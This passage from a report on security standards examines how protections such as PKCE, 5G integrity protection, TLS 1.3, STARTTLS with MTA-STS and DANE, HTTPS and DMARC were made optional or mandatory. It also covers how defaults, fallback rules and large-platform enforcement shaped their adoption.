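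On a phone, a malicious app could register to receive the bank's reply and steal the authorization code. The bank had no good way to tell that app from the real one, because a secret built into an app on millions of phones doesn't stay secret. In 2015 the IETF published a solution, Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), as a separate document.

1. The app generates a long random string and keeps it. With the login request it sends a hash of the string, which is a fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original.
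2. The bank stores the hash and issues the code.
3. The app returns the code together with the original string. The bank hashes the string and refuses the request if the result doesn't match.

A thief who has only the code cannot complete the third step.

In 2017 the IETF's guidance for apps installed on phones and computers made PKCE a MUST. PKCE also turned out to help websites that can keep a secret, because it prevents an attacker from inserting a victim's stolen code into the attacker's own session. In January 2025, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) required PKCE for applications that cannot keep a secret and recommended it for the rest. It also required every authorization server to support PKCE.

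OAuth 2.1 goes further. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, it requires PKCE whenever an application obtains access through a code, though the drafts have allowed an exception for some applications that use an equivalent check. OAuth 2.1 is still unfinished. Its 17th draft appeared in October 2026, and under the timetable listed with the 2025 draft by Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, the working group would submit it for approval in December 2026.

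PKCE spread because it was easy to try. OAuth requires servers to ignore request parameters they don't recognise, so an app could send a PKCE hash to every server without first checking for support. If a server ignored the hash, the login still worked, but without the extra protection. The code is also short, since it needs only a random string and a standard hash function.

Because PKCE started as an extension, developers had time to test it on the applications that needed it most, and the IETF strengthened the wording as evidence accumulated. But the process took about ten years, during which a server could conform to OAuth 2.0 without PKCE.

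### 5G: equipment has the protection, operators decide

Mobile networks have long encrypted the data sent between a phone and a base station, but encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. In 4G, the sender combines each bit of the message p with a bit of a secret stream k to get the encrypted message c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who knows p and wants the receiver to read q instead can send c ⊕ p ⊕ q, which decrypts to q.

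Take p = 1010 and k = 0110, so that c = 1100. To turn the message into q = 1001 without knowing k, the attacker computes p ⊕ q = 0011 and sends 1100 ⊕ 0011 = 1111. The receiver decrypts this as 1111 ⊕ 0110 = 1001. In *Breaking LTE on Layer Two*, Rupprecht, Kohls and colleagues (2019) used this technique to redirect a phone's domain-name lookups, which let them send the user to a fake website.

Integrity protection stops the attack by adding a short code, computed with a secret key, to each packet. If anyone alters the packet, the code no longer matches. In TS 33.501, its security specification for 5G, 3GPP states that phones and base stations "shall support" integrity protection of user data, but that it is "optional to use". The operator's network signals to the base station whether the protection is required, preferred or not needed. 3GPP made integrity protection mandatory to use for the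 signalling messages that control the connection, except for some emergency calls.

The specification makes the protection optional because it requires extra processing and makes packets larger. It adds a 4-byte code, which is about 0.3% of a 1,500-byte packet but nearly 7% of a 60-byte one, a typical size for voice. Early 5G phones could also limit the protection to 64 kilobits per second, far too slow for video. The next release removed this reason for leaving it off by requiring phones to support it at full speed, but it didn't require operators to turn it on.

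Measurements of live networks suggest that many operators don't use all the security features available to them. In *European 5G Security in the Wild*, Lasierra and colleagues (2023) recorded signalling traffic in several Spanish cities and found that operators had only partly deployed 5G's new security features. Users remained exposed to some attacks known from 4G, and earlier measurements in China had given similar results. In *LTE Security Disabled*, Chlosta and colleagues (2019) tested twelve 4G networks in five European countries and found insecure configurations in four of the networks. Both studies predate much of today's 5G, so current figures may be better.

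Unlike with IPsec, the equipment here includes the feature. But turning it on reduces the operator's capacity, while any tampering harms its customers, who can't easily see the setting. HTTPS protects much of what customers send, so the operator has even less reason to turn the feature on.

### Why drafters leave features optional

Drafters can be wrong about what will be secure or useful in five years. In 2006 the IPsec specifications still required the DES encryption method, while Loughney wrote that IPv6 developers SHOULD NOT support it because its 56-bit keys were too short. A developer could not follow both. The IETF now keeps the list of required algorithms in separate documents that it can replace, and Jankiewicz added that IPsec products must be able to move to new algorithms. This works when a component has a ready substitute. But if a protection is new and untested, an early MUST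 can force vendors to build the wrong thing into thousands of products and support it for years.

A requirement is also hardest on small implementers. When most of the web was unencrypted, websites had to pay for certificates, and Bucknall and colleagues cite research that found HTTPS too complicated to deploy even for people who knew the field. A large company can hire a specialist, but a volunteer who maintains a free tool may ignore the rule, or give up and leave the market to larger firms.

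Some devices also have physical limits. Opponents of mandatory encryption in HTTP/2 pointed to printers, fridges and routers with weak processors. Certificates expire, so someone has to renew them on devices that may sit in a cupboard for a decade. Chown accepts that devices short of memory, bandwidth or power may need to omit some IPv6 features, but asks designers to consider the effect on other devices on the same link.

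The failure of OSI, the official rival to the internet's protocols, is the classic warning against specifying too much. National delegations spent several years negotiating complete standards before anyone had a working product. Bucknall and colleagues explain that reconciling the delegations' competing interests made the specifications so complex that companies struggled to build products that worked together. The IETF, by contrast, expected proposals to come with working implementations and revised the proposals as people used them.

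OSI is weaker evidence for making security optional than it may seem, because it suffered from too many options as well as too much specification. Its committees often settled disagreements by including everyone's preferred method. The transport layer, which carries data between two computers, came in five classes, and two products that had chosen different classes might be unable to communicate. OSI is still evidence for waiting for working products before requiring a feature.

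### TLS 1.3 removed the weak choices

Earlier versions of TLS let the two sides negotiate from a long list of cryptographic methods, including deliberately weak "export" methods. The United States relaxed its export rules around 2000, but many servers kept accepting these methods. In 2015 researchers showed with the FREAK and Logjam attacks that someone in the middle of a connection could downgrade it to an export method and break its 512-bit keys, even when both sides supported strong encryption.

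When the IETF published TLS 1.3 in 2018, it removed old methods instead of discouraging them. It dropped compression, renegotiation, several outdated ciphers and a key exchange method that let anyone who later stole a server's key decrypt recorded traffic. The base specification defines five combinations of ciphers and hash functions.

Some banks asked the working group to keep the old key exchange because they relied on it to inspect traffic inside their own networks. The group refused, and ETSI later published a variant of TLS 1.3 for data centres that permits such inspection. Nottingham had warned about this kind of departure, but browsers and major websites still adopted the IETF's version. TLS 1.3 set up connections faster, and products could support it alongside TLS 1.2, so those that adopted it could still connect to those that hadn't.

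TLS 1.3 shows that a strict standard can succeed, but its designers had a mature replacement for nearly everything they removed. Drafters who want to require a new kind of protection, such as a way for one agent to prove whose instructions it is following, may not have that advantage.

### Extension points decay when nobody uses them

A common compromise is to leave a protection out of the first version and add it later through an extension point, a place in the protocol reserved for new features. RFC 9170, *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), explains why this can fail. If an extension point goes unused for years, software encounters only the existing values. Some of that software rejects anything else, even though under the standard it should accept or ignore new values, and nobody notices the fault until someone tries to add a feature.

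A TLS client was supposed to announce the newest version it supported, and an older server would reply with an older version. But some servers and network equipment broke the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number. The designers of TLS 1.3 therefore had to label its opening message as TLS 1.2 and put the real version number in an extension that faulty equipment would ignore.

Thomson and Pauly recommend using extension points regularly so that faults show up early. Where no real extension exists yet, software can send meaningless reserved values, a practice known as GREASE. A server that rejects them fails at once, while its developers can still fix it. PKCE benefited from similar conditions because OAuth servers already routinely handled extra parameters.

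Drafters who plan to make an optional feature required later need to prepare for the change in the first version. That version should include at least one extension that products use, and its conformance tests should check that products tolerate unknown values.

### Criteria for choosing a level

Drafters should first consider whether the feature is mature, because a protection that doesn't work won't help at any requirement level. A reasonable test is whether at least two independent teams have built it, whether their products work together, and whether it has survived attempts to break it. If not, it belongs in an optional extension. The drafters should also write down what evidence would justify promoting it and when they will review that evidence, or the feature may wait ten years, as PKCE did.

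The choice also depends on who is harmed if the feature is missing. If it is mainly the company that omits it, a SHOULD may be enough. Harm to customers or strangers, as with 5G integrity protection, is the strongest reason to write MUST.

A MUST can take effect sooner if the feature works when only one side implements it. A server can limit an agent's permissions or refuse weak encryption without new software at the other end, although refusing weak encryption will cut off clients that support nothing stronger. IPsec, PKCE and integrity protection need support on both sides. For features like these, drafters can require support first, then require use from a stated date or in the next version. If they never require use, the feature can be supported but left switched off, as happened in 5G.

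Finally, somebody outside the company should be able to test the feature. Anyone can check whether a website's HTTP/2 connection uses encryption, and a tester can send an OAuth server the wrong string to see whether it refuses, but testing a mobile network takes special equipment. If nobody can test a requirement, careless companies avoid an expense that honest ones take on, so it is often worth rewriting the requirement so that outsiders can check the result. For example, an outsider can't see whether a server keeps records of an agent's actions, but can test a rule that the server must give customers their own records on request.

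| Situation | Suitable level |
|---|---|
| The feature is immature | Optional extension, with a review date and conditions for promotion |
| Mature, and its absence mainly harms the company that omits it | SHOULD, with the valid exceptions listed |
| Mature, its absence harms others, and one side can apply it alone | Mandatory to use for that side |
| Mature, its absence harms others, and it needs both sides | Mandatory to implement now, mandatory to use from a stated date |
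| Most products can support it but some devices cannot | Conditional requirement that exempts those devices by a measurable limit, such as memory |

The exemption in the last row needs a limit that a tester can check, such as "devices with less than 256 kilobytes of memory", because manufacturers would like their products to count as constrained. An exemption for "devices for which the feature is impractical" would let them decide for themselves whether to comply, which turns the MUST back into a SHOULD.

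## Setting defaults and preventing fallback to the unsafe mode

Even when a standard says that every product MUST include a protection, the protection may go unused. Two products that both have it may communicate without it because one came with it switched off, or because setup failed and both continued anyway. Email and the web both started without encryption and later added TLS. The web now uses it almost everywhere, but many mail servers still send messages in plain text when encryption fails.

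### How mail servers agree to encrypt

When Alice emails Bob, her provider's mail server sends the message to his provider's server using a protocol called SMTP. SMTP had no encryption until 2002, when an extension called STARTTLS let servers switch to TLS early in the connection.

1. Alice's server connects without encryption and asks which features Bob's server supports.
2. Bob's server replies with a list. If it can encrypt, the list includes STARTTLS.
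3. Alice's server sends the command STARTTLS, and Bob's server accepts.
4. The servers set up TLS, and the message travels through the encrypted connection.

If STARTTLS is missing from the list, or step 4 fails, Alice's server normally sends the message in plain text, and neither Alice nor Bob sees a warning. The list travels unencrypted, so anyone who controls a network between the servers can remove STARTTLS from it, and Alice's server then treats Bob's as unable to encrypt. Even when encryption starts, Alice's server usually accepts any certificate, so it can't distinguish Bob's server from an impostor's.

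Encryption can also fail to start when no attacker is involved. In *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (2015), Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues examined the five most popular mail server programs, which ran 97% of the servers the researchers could identify. All five could encrypt both incoming and outgoing mail, but their default settings differed.

| Program | Requests encryption when sending | Offers encryption when receiving |
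|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Yes | Yes |
| Postfix | No | Yes |
| Exim | Yes | No |
| Sendmail | Yes | No |
| qmail | No | No |

With these defaults, only 6 of the 25 pairings of sender and receiver would encrypt a message. Mail between two Postfix servers would travel in plain text because Postfix did not request encryption when sending. Exim did not offer encryption when receiving, so mail between two Exim servers would also be unencrypted. A server needs a certificate to offer encryption. Postfix and Exchange created one during installation, but administrators had to provide one for the other three programs.

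The same study scanned the mail servers of the million most popular websites in April 2015 and analysed 16 months of Gmail's connection records. Of the 792,494 domains with a working mail server, 82% offered STARTTLS, but only about a third had a trusted certificate that matched the server's name. Over those 16 months, the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail rose from 52% to 80%, and the encrypted share of its incoming mail rose from 33% to 60%. Much of the outgoing increase came within three weeks in May 2014, probably because Yahoo and Outlook turned on STARTTLS.

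Durumeric and colleagues also found 41,405 servers for which something on the network had garbled the offer of encryption or the command to start it. In the worst case, this affected 96% of the mail sent from Tunisia to Gmail. Some of the equipment responsible was probably installed for legitimate filtering. Cisco, for example, advertised security products that overwrote the STARTTLS command with Xs so that a company could inspect its mail. Administrators may not have realised that their users' messages then crossed the internet in plain text.

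Fallback is still common. In *They Will See Johnny's Message*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) set up a receiving server that accepted only post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, but still allowed unencrypted mail. Six of the eight email providers they tested could not meet the encryption requirement, and four of those six delivered the mail in plain text. The stricter requirement left that mail unencrypted even though the four providers could have used ordinary encryption.

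### The case for opportunistic encryption

Opportunistic encryption means encrypting when possible and continuing without encryption when not. In 2014 the IETF published Viktor Dukhovni's defence of it, RFC 7435, subtitled "Some Protection Most of the Time". Dukhovni takes plain text as the baseline, so he counts any encryption as an improvement, and he argues that software should use the best protection the other side supports.

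APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024) describes three options for a mail server that receives an untrusted certificate: encrypt anyway, send in plain text or refuse to send. Most servers encrypt anyway, which still delivers the message and keeps out anyone who is only listening. Eavesdroppers can then no longer copy everything on a cable unnoticed. They have to interfere with individual connections, which leaves traces that researchers can count. If Gmail had refused unencrypted connections in April 2015, it would have rejected about 40% of its incoming mail.

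This arrangement's weakness is that it gives nobody a reason to adopt something safer. Durumeric and colleagues observed that senders didn't check certificates, so mail server operators had little incentive to buy and maintain proper ones. Without those, senders couldn't start checking. *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email* (Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung, 2025) found that 93% of sending domains tested between February 2023 and November 2024 still accepted any certificate.

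Opportunistic encryption is therefore a good way to start when most of the systems at the other end can't yet encrypt. But the standard also needs to let systems that are ready for stronger protection announce this with a signal that an attacker can't remove.

### MTA-STS and DANE

Email has two such mechanisms. With MTA-STS, Bob's domain publishes a policy over HTTPS, listing its mail servers and stating how long senders should remember the policy. In "enforce" mode, a sender that supports MTA-STS must not deliver the message unless it can set up TLS with a valid certificate. In "testing" mode, it may deliver anyway. An attacker who interferes the first time Alice's server looks for the policy can still hide it, a weakness known as trust on first use.

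DANE, the DNSSEC add-on for mail, avoids that weakness because the sender can verify at every delivery whether a certificate record should exist.

The table combines figures from URIports' *MTA-STS adoption* (2026), Ashiq and colleagues, and DMARCguard's *What is DANE*, which reports an ongoing survey by Dukhovni and a study from TU Dresden.

| Measure | MTA-STS | DANE |
|---|---|---|
| Popular domains that publish it | 0.7% of the top million (January 2026) | 0.1% of about 4 million (2024) |
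| Total count | 68,030 domains under .com, .net, .org and .se (September 2024) | About 3.95 million domains worldwide |
| Sending domains that check it (2023–2024) | 20% | 30% |

The last row probably overstates checking, because it comes from people who volunteered to have their mail tested.

DANE covers far more domains than MTA-STS, even though it depends on DNSSEC. A hosting company can add DANE records for its own mail servers, which covers every customer whose domain is signed, while MTA-STS requires action for each domain. According to SIDN's *Growth of DANE security for mail slows down*, the hosting company One.com accounted for 1.2 million DANE domains in September 2021, when the worldwide total was about 2.8 million.

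MTA-STS has stronger support among the largest companies. Google and Microsoft enforce it on the mail they send. Berezin (2026) calculated from July 2026 data, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, that the two companies also receive mail for 38.6% of popular domains with email. If either of them published policies for its customers by default, uptake could rise quickly.

About 54% of the popular domains with MTA-STS enforce it and 45% are in testing mode. These shares have been stable for three years, from which URIports infers that testing is usually temporary. But they would also be stable if many domains stayed in testing indefinitely while new ones joined both groups, as happens with DMARC policies that specify no action. Only tracking individual domains over time could show which explanation is right.

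### How HTTPS became normal

Browsers show an error if a website's HTTPS certificate is invalid, so a website needs a valid certificate to use HTTPS, while a mail server can use STARTTLS without one. For years, this requirement and the cost of certificates discouraged website owners from adopting HTTPS. Helme recalled in *The encrypted web is coming* that many hosting companies also charged extra for it.

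Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates in late 2015. A program on the web server proves that the server controls the domain, obtains the certificate and renews it automatically. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017.

Websites came under other pressure to adopt HTTPS around the same time. Google ranked HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results. The White House budget office required federal websites to use HTTPS by the end of 2016. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who entered passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages, and browsers reserved some new features for HTTPS sites.

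Websites could also use HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a 2012 standard that lets a site instruct browsers to use only HTTPS for a stated period. A browser that has received this instruction does not fall back to HTTP. Browsers also come with a built-in list of sites that require HTTPS, which protects the first visit to those sites.

The figures below come from Felt and colleagues and from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), an announcement by Google's Chrome security team.

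| Date | What the figure counts | Share using HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Page visits in Chrome | 30–45% |
| April 2016 | Top million websites that redirect visitors to HTTPS | 5% |
| February 2017 | Top million websites that redirect visitors to HTTPS | 10% |
| About 2020 | Page visits in Chrome | 95–99% |
| October 2025 | Visits to public sites in Chrome on Linux | Nearly 97% |
| October 2025 | Visits to public sites in Chrome on Windows | 98% |
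| October 2025 | Visits to public sites in Chrome on Android and Mac | Over 99% |

HTTPS accounted for a much larger share of visits than of websites because a minority of popular sites supported it and received most of the traffic, as Thompson, Savage and colleagues noted in 2018. The 2025 figures leave out private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which trusted certificates are still hard to get. Including them lowers the HTTPS share on Linux to 84%.

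In October 2026, Chrome began asking users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site, as announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026). The setting had been optional since 2022, according to *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026).

### Can the causes be separated?

Felt and colleagues attributed the growth of HTTPS among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and website-building services such as Squarespace, and its growth among the largest sites to public demand and the features that browsers reserved for HTTPS. They worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco and knew the subject well, but these explanations are judgements, and their data can't isolate any one cause.

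HSTS and the federal rule can be partly ruled out as causes. By February 2017, only 3% of the top million sites used HSTS, too few to have driven the early growth. It mainly keeps visitors on HTTPS once a site has adopted HTTPS. The federal rule applied directly only to US government sites, although it may have influenced others in ways nobody has measured.

Free certificates alone don't seem to have been enough. They were available worldwide, yet in February 2017, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS in the United States, compared with only 36% in Japan. Mail servers could use the same free certificates, but most senders still don't check them. Mail has no equivalent of a browser that warns its user. This suggests that browser warnings mattered, though email and the web differ in many other ways.

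The causes also depended on one another, so assigning each a percentage of the result would make little sense. In 2015 a warning on every unencrypted page would have interrupted more than half of all visits, and people would soon have learned to ignore it. When Chrome tried such warnings on a small share of users in 2025, the typical user saw fewer than one a week. In the threshold model, free certificates lowered the cost c, and the growth in HTTPS that followed made it practical for browsers to raise s, the benefit of adopting alone, by penalising sites without HTTPS.

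Progress stalled after about 2020, even though certificates were still free. Google contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic and found that many could have switched without much difficulty but hadn't paid attention to the issue. Free tools had helped those who wanted to switch, but the rest needed a reason to do so.

### Choosing the default in reference software

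Reference software is the official or most widely copied implementation of a standard, such as MCP's developer kits. Many developers keep its default settings, so its maintainers often decide what others run.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) tracked post-quantum encryption on 684,494 web domains from July 2025 to March 2026. Support for the most common method rose from 31% to 49%, and of the 336,921 domains that supported it at the end, all but two also chose it by default. Another method had support on 37,831 domains, none of which chose it by default. A survey that counted only support would have recorded both methods as adopted.

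A protection can be on by default only if the software supplies whatever the protection needs. Postfix could offer encryption immediately because it made its own certificate. A developer kit that requires authentication would have to create keys or set up a login during installation, or developers would switch authentication off to get their first program running.

When a feature has a bad default, the share of traffic that uses it is lower than the share of products that support it. Drafters can detect a bad default before release by installing two copies of the product, leaving the settings unchanged, and checking whether the copies use the protection with each other, a test that would have revealed the problem with Postfix.

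Reference software can spread mistakes just as widely. In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official kits take a start-up command from the configuration and pass it to the operating system without checking it. Bucknall and colleagues note that every server built on the kits inherits this behaviour. Anthropic replied that MCP's design assumes a trusted configuration and that developers of host applications must add the safeguards.

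### Deciding whether failure stops the connection

When a check fails, software can refuse to connect, carry on silently or ask the user. Chrome's new setting tries HTTPS first, asks permission before connecting without it, and doesn't keep asking about sites the user visits regularly. This works because someone is there to answer. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, so a standard for agents will usually have to specify whether to refuse or carry on.

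If the fallback rule is too lenient, nobody complains, because every message arrives. The failure shows only in connection records, for example as a sudden drop in the share of encrypted connections from one country. A standard that permits fallback should therefore require products to record each fallback and its reason.

A rule that is too strict causes lost connections and support calls, and leads operators to switch the whole feature off. Ashiq and colleagues examined 68,030 domains with MTA-STS and found that 29.6% had misconfigured it. Only 640 of these risked losing mail, largely because most of the others had errors that caused senders to ignore the policy or were not in enforce mode. If every error had blocked delivery, about 20,000 domains would have had trouble receiving mail from senders that check the policy.

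A standard that allows fallback should also specify the next acceptable mode. The experiment by Park and colleagues shows why a receiver should stop accepting plain text before it stops accepting older encryption.

### Remembering what the other side supports

An attacker can hide a server's offer of encryption only from a client that isn't already set to require it. That requirement can come from an earlier connection, as with HSTS and MTA-STS, from signed DNS records, as with DANE, or from a list supplied with the software. A list protects even the first connection, but it gets harder to maintain as it grows.

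When software remembers a policy from earlier visits, the standard's drafter has to decide how long that memory lasts. Suppose a policy expires after a week and a company sends Bob one invoice a month. Unless the company's server renews the policy in between, every invoice is a first contact, and an attacker can hide the policy each time. This error is hard to spot because mail keeps arriving. Testers can look for it by removing the offer of the safe mode after a realistic gap between messages and checking whether the sender refuses to deliver.

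If clients remember a security policy for too long, errors appear when the domain's operator changes supplier or makes a mistake. A website that sets HSTS for six months and then loses HTTPS can lock out returning visitors for the rest of that time. Ashiq and colleagues found 1,023 domains whose MTA-STS policy named entirely different mail servers from those in use, and 63% of these policies matched servers the domain had used before.

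A standard also needs a procedure for turning the feature off. A domain that wants to drop MTA-STS should first publish a policy with the mode "none", then wait for senders' copies of the old policy to expire. None of the eight largest companies that host these policies followed the full procedure when a customer left. Some kept serving the old policy, which could block mail after the customer moved to a new provider. Drafters can reduce this risk by having senders store policies for only about a day at first, lengthening that period as errors become rare, and requiring products to implement the exit procedure.

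### Ending the old mode

An old mode is easier to end when one company deals directly with everyone who uses it. An email provider can tell its own customers to change a setting. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, reported that many servers were disabling unencrypted connections from mail apps, while mail between providers could still fall back to plain text.

Google introduced Chrome's warning about unencrypted websites in stages. It offered the warning as an option in 2022, tested it on a small share of users, and announced in October 2025 when it would become the default. During 2026, Google turned the warning on first for the more than one billion people who had chosen extra protection, then for everyone. This schedule gave website owners a year's notice and Google time to contact the companies with the most unencrypted traffic.

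A shorter deadline can work when few organisations have to act first. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, Google says it intends Chrome to stop trusting one older type of certificate authority key from 15 March 2027. Visitors to sites that still depend on these keys will see a full-page warning. Google had already contacted every authority that uses them, though the affected websites still have to replace their certificates.

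Ending the old mode too early causes a surge in warnings and failed connections, and people learn to click through the warnings or stay on old software. If it ends too late, its share of traffic stops falling while the remaining users have no plans to move, as happened with unencrypted websites after 2020. Drafters can guard against both problems by setting an end date in the first version of the standard, publishing the old mode's share of traffic every few months, and allowing a postponement only for a stated reason.

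MCP already has an old method of client registration to retire. In November 2025 it introduced a new way for clients to register with servers, partly because server developers often got the old one wrong, but it kept the old one as a fallback for compatibility.

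## Enforcement by large platforms, as with email authentication

Companies that receive a large share of the traffic can refuse it from anyone who keeps using an unsafe mode, which the writers of a standard can't do even if they set a date for ending that mode. Google and Yahoo have used this power since 2024, and Microsoft since 2025, to push companies to adopt email authentication, which lets a receiving server check whether a message comes from the domain it names.

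### One genuine message and one forged one

An email carries two sender addresses. The recipient sees the one in the From line. Mail servers use the other, the envelope address, to return messages they can't deliver. The original mail protocol verifies neither, so anyone can put a bank's address in both.

Two methods check part of this. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on the list for the domain in the envelope address. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs each message, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a key that the signing domain publishes. But neither method checks the address Bob sees. An attacker who owns attacker.example can pass both checks with that domain and still write the bank's address in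 the From line.

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap by requiring the domain in the From line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM, a requirement called alignment.

| | Genuine message | Forged message |
|---|---|---|
| Address Bob sees | service@bank.example | service@bank.example |
| Envelope address | bounces@mail.bank.example | x@attacker.example |
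| SPF | Pass for mail.bank.example | Pass for attacker.example |
| DKIM | Pass for bank.example | Pass for attacker.example |
| Alignment | Both match the From line | Neither matches |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail |

A message needs only one aligned pass to satisfy DMARC. The genuine message would still pass if its DKIM signature broke in transit, because mail.bank.example and bank.example belong to the same organisation. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) calls this relaxed alignment and notes that nearly all domain owners find it sufficient. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical.

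When a message fails, Bob's provider looks up the policy in the bank's DMARC record. A policy of "none" means the bank has stated no preference about what to do. "Quarantine" means the provider should treat the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder, and "reject" means the provider should refuse it. Providers don't have to comply, and many treat the result as one signal among several.

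The record can also give an address for reports. Participating providers then send regular summaries of the mail they received in the bank's name. The bank can use these to find systems it had forgotten, such as an outside payroll service, before it asks anyone to reject its mail.

DMARC does not stop mail from a lookalike domain such as bank-example.com, or mail that displays a false name beside a genuine address. It also depends on a carefully limited SPF list of the addresses allowed to send a domain's mail. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, examined more than 12 million domains and found that 34.7% allowed over 100,000 internet addresses to send their mail. Someone who gains the use of one of those addresses can send forged mail that passes SPF with full alignment, so even a reject policy won't stop it.

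### Ten years of voluntary adoption

The IETF first published DMARC in 2015 as an Informational document, a category outside its standards track, as DMARCguard notes. The standards-track version, RFC 9989, appeared in May 2026. By then Google and Yahoo had required large senders to use DMARC for more than two years, so its formal status can't explain its adoption.

Few domains adopted DMARC in its early years. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) reports that 4.6% of the million most popular domains published a DMARC record in 2017, or 5.5% of those set up to receive mail. SPF, which dates from 2003, was much more common. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which about 37% of the top million domains had an SPF record, and their own 2023 measurement found 60.2%.

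*Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) argued that such protocols need outside incentives to reach a critical mass. It suggested that policymakers or major email providers might compel banks, government agencies and other owners of sensitive domains to publish records.

In 2022, Google began with a smaller requirement that applied to all senders: mail to Gmail addresses had to have some form of authentication. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%.

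### The bulk-sender rules

In the same October 2023 announcement, Google set out stricter rules for bulk senders, which Yahoo publicly supported. The rules took effect in February 2024 and apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google counts all mail from the same primary domain together, and a domain that reaches the limit once remains a bulk sender permanently. The penalties in Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* vary by requirement.

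| Requirement | Penalty for missing it |
|---|---|
| Mail passes both SPF and DKIM | Temporary or permanent refusal, or the spam folder |
| The From line aligns with SPF or DKIM | Temporary or permanent refusal, or the spam folder |
| The connection uses TLS | Temporary or permanent refusal, or the spam folder |
| The domain has a DMARC record, for which a policy of none is enough | No help from Google with delivery problems |
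| Marketing mail has one-click unsubscribe | No help from Google with delivery problems |
| Users report no more than 0.3% of the mail as spam | No help from Google with delivery problems |

A missing DMARC record may have worse consequences than the table shows, because the same FAQ lists an error code for senders whose mail Google has slowed down because they lack one.

Google is strictest about the parts that help it filter mail. Once bulk mail passes the authentication and alignment checks, Google can link each message to a domain and judge that domain by its complaint record. This doesn't require a reject policy, which mainly helps the company whose name an attacker forges and the people who receive the forgeries. Google's minimum requirements therefore made sense for Google but left much of DMARC's protection optional.

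Google introduced the penalties in stages. TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* reported that bulk senders first received temporary errors on a small portion of their non-compliant messages. Google then began rejecting some non-compliant mail. Stripo, which makes email-design software, quotes Google's example of a sender whose mail is 75% compliant, who would lose only a percentage of the remaining 25%. If that percentage were 10%, the sender would lose 2.5% of its mail, a noticeable but manageable loss.

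In November 2025, Google announced that it was "ramping up" enforcement, with permanent as well as temporary rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) pointed out that the requirements hadn't changed. Satish M's *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (2026) reports that they were still the same a year later.

Since 5 May 2025, Microsoft has required SPF, DKIM and DMARC from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts. According to the email security company Red Sift, Microsoft had planned to put non-compliant mail in the junk folder but switched to rejecting it. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder as the first step and rejection as a possible second one, so a sender reading that page could misjudge the risk.

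### What Google reports

Google later released more figures, which Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays from a Forbes article. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, with 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed best practice. If the first two figures cover the same period, Gmail still received about 143 billion unauthenticated messages, instead of about 408 billion.

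These changes are large, and their timing fits the rules. But the figures count messages without authentication, so a spammer who sets up SPF and DKIM for a newly bought domain drops out of them. As Herr and Levine explain, a DMARC pass confirms only that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name, not that the message is safe or wanted.

Google has also published a figure closer to actual harm. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) wrote that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credited security features launched that year and described several new AI models, but didn't mention the sender rules. The rules may have contributed, since filters work better when they can identify a message's sender, but Google hasn't published anything that separates their effect from that of the new features.

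### Published by many, enforced by fewer

Berezin, who runs a daily scan of the million most popular domains, found 458,467 with a DMARC record in July 2026. About 215,000 of those (46.9%) enforced it. Other surveys give very different figures.

| Survey | Domains examined | Publish DMARC | Publishers that enforce | All domains that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, 2022 | Registered domains in general | 3% | 48% | About 1.5% |
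| DMARCguard, 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42% | 12.8% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Most popular million | 45.8% | 46.9% | 21.5% |

Most of the difference in publishing rates comes from which domains were sampled. Popular domains tend to belong to organisations with technical staff and a lot of mail to deliver, while many registered domains have no website and send no mail. The survey in *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) also predates the bulk-sender rules.

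The enforcement rate depends on the denominator, even within one survey. DMARCguard's *DMARC Adoption 2026* (2026) gives a headline figure of 12.8% of all domains, but the share is 42% among domains that publish a record. Surveys also define enforcement differently. Berezin counts a domain as enforcing only if it applies quarantine or reject to all of its mail, which excludes domains that were phasing in a policy on a percentage of messages. RFC 9989 has removed that percentage setting and added a simple test flag.

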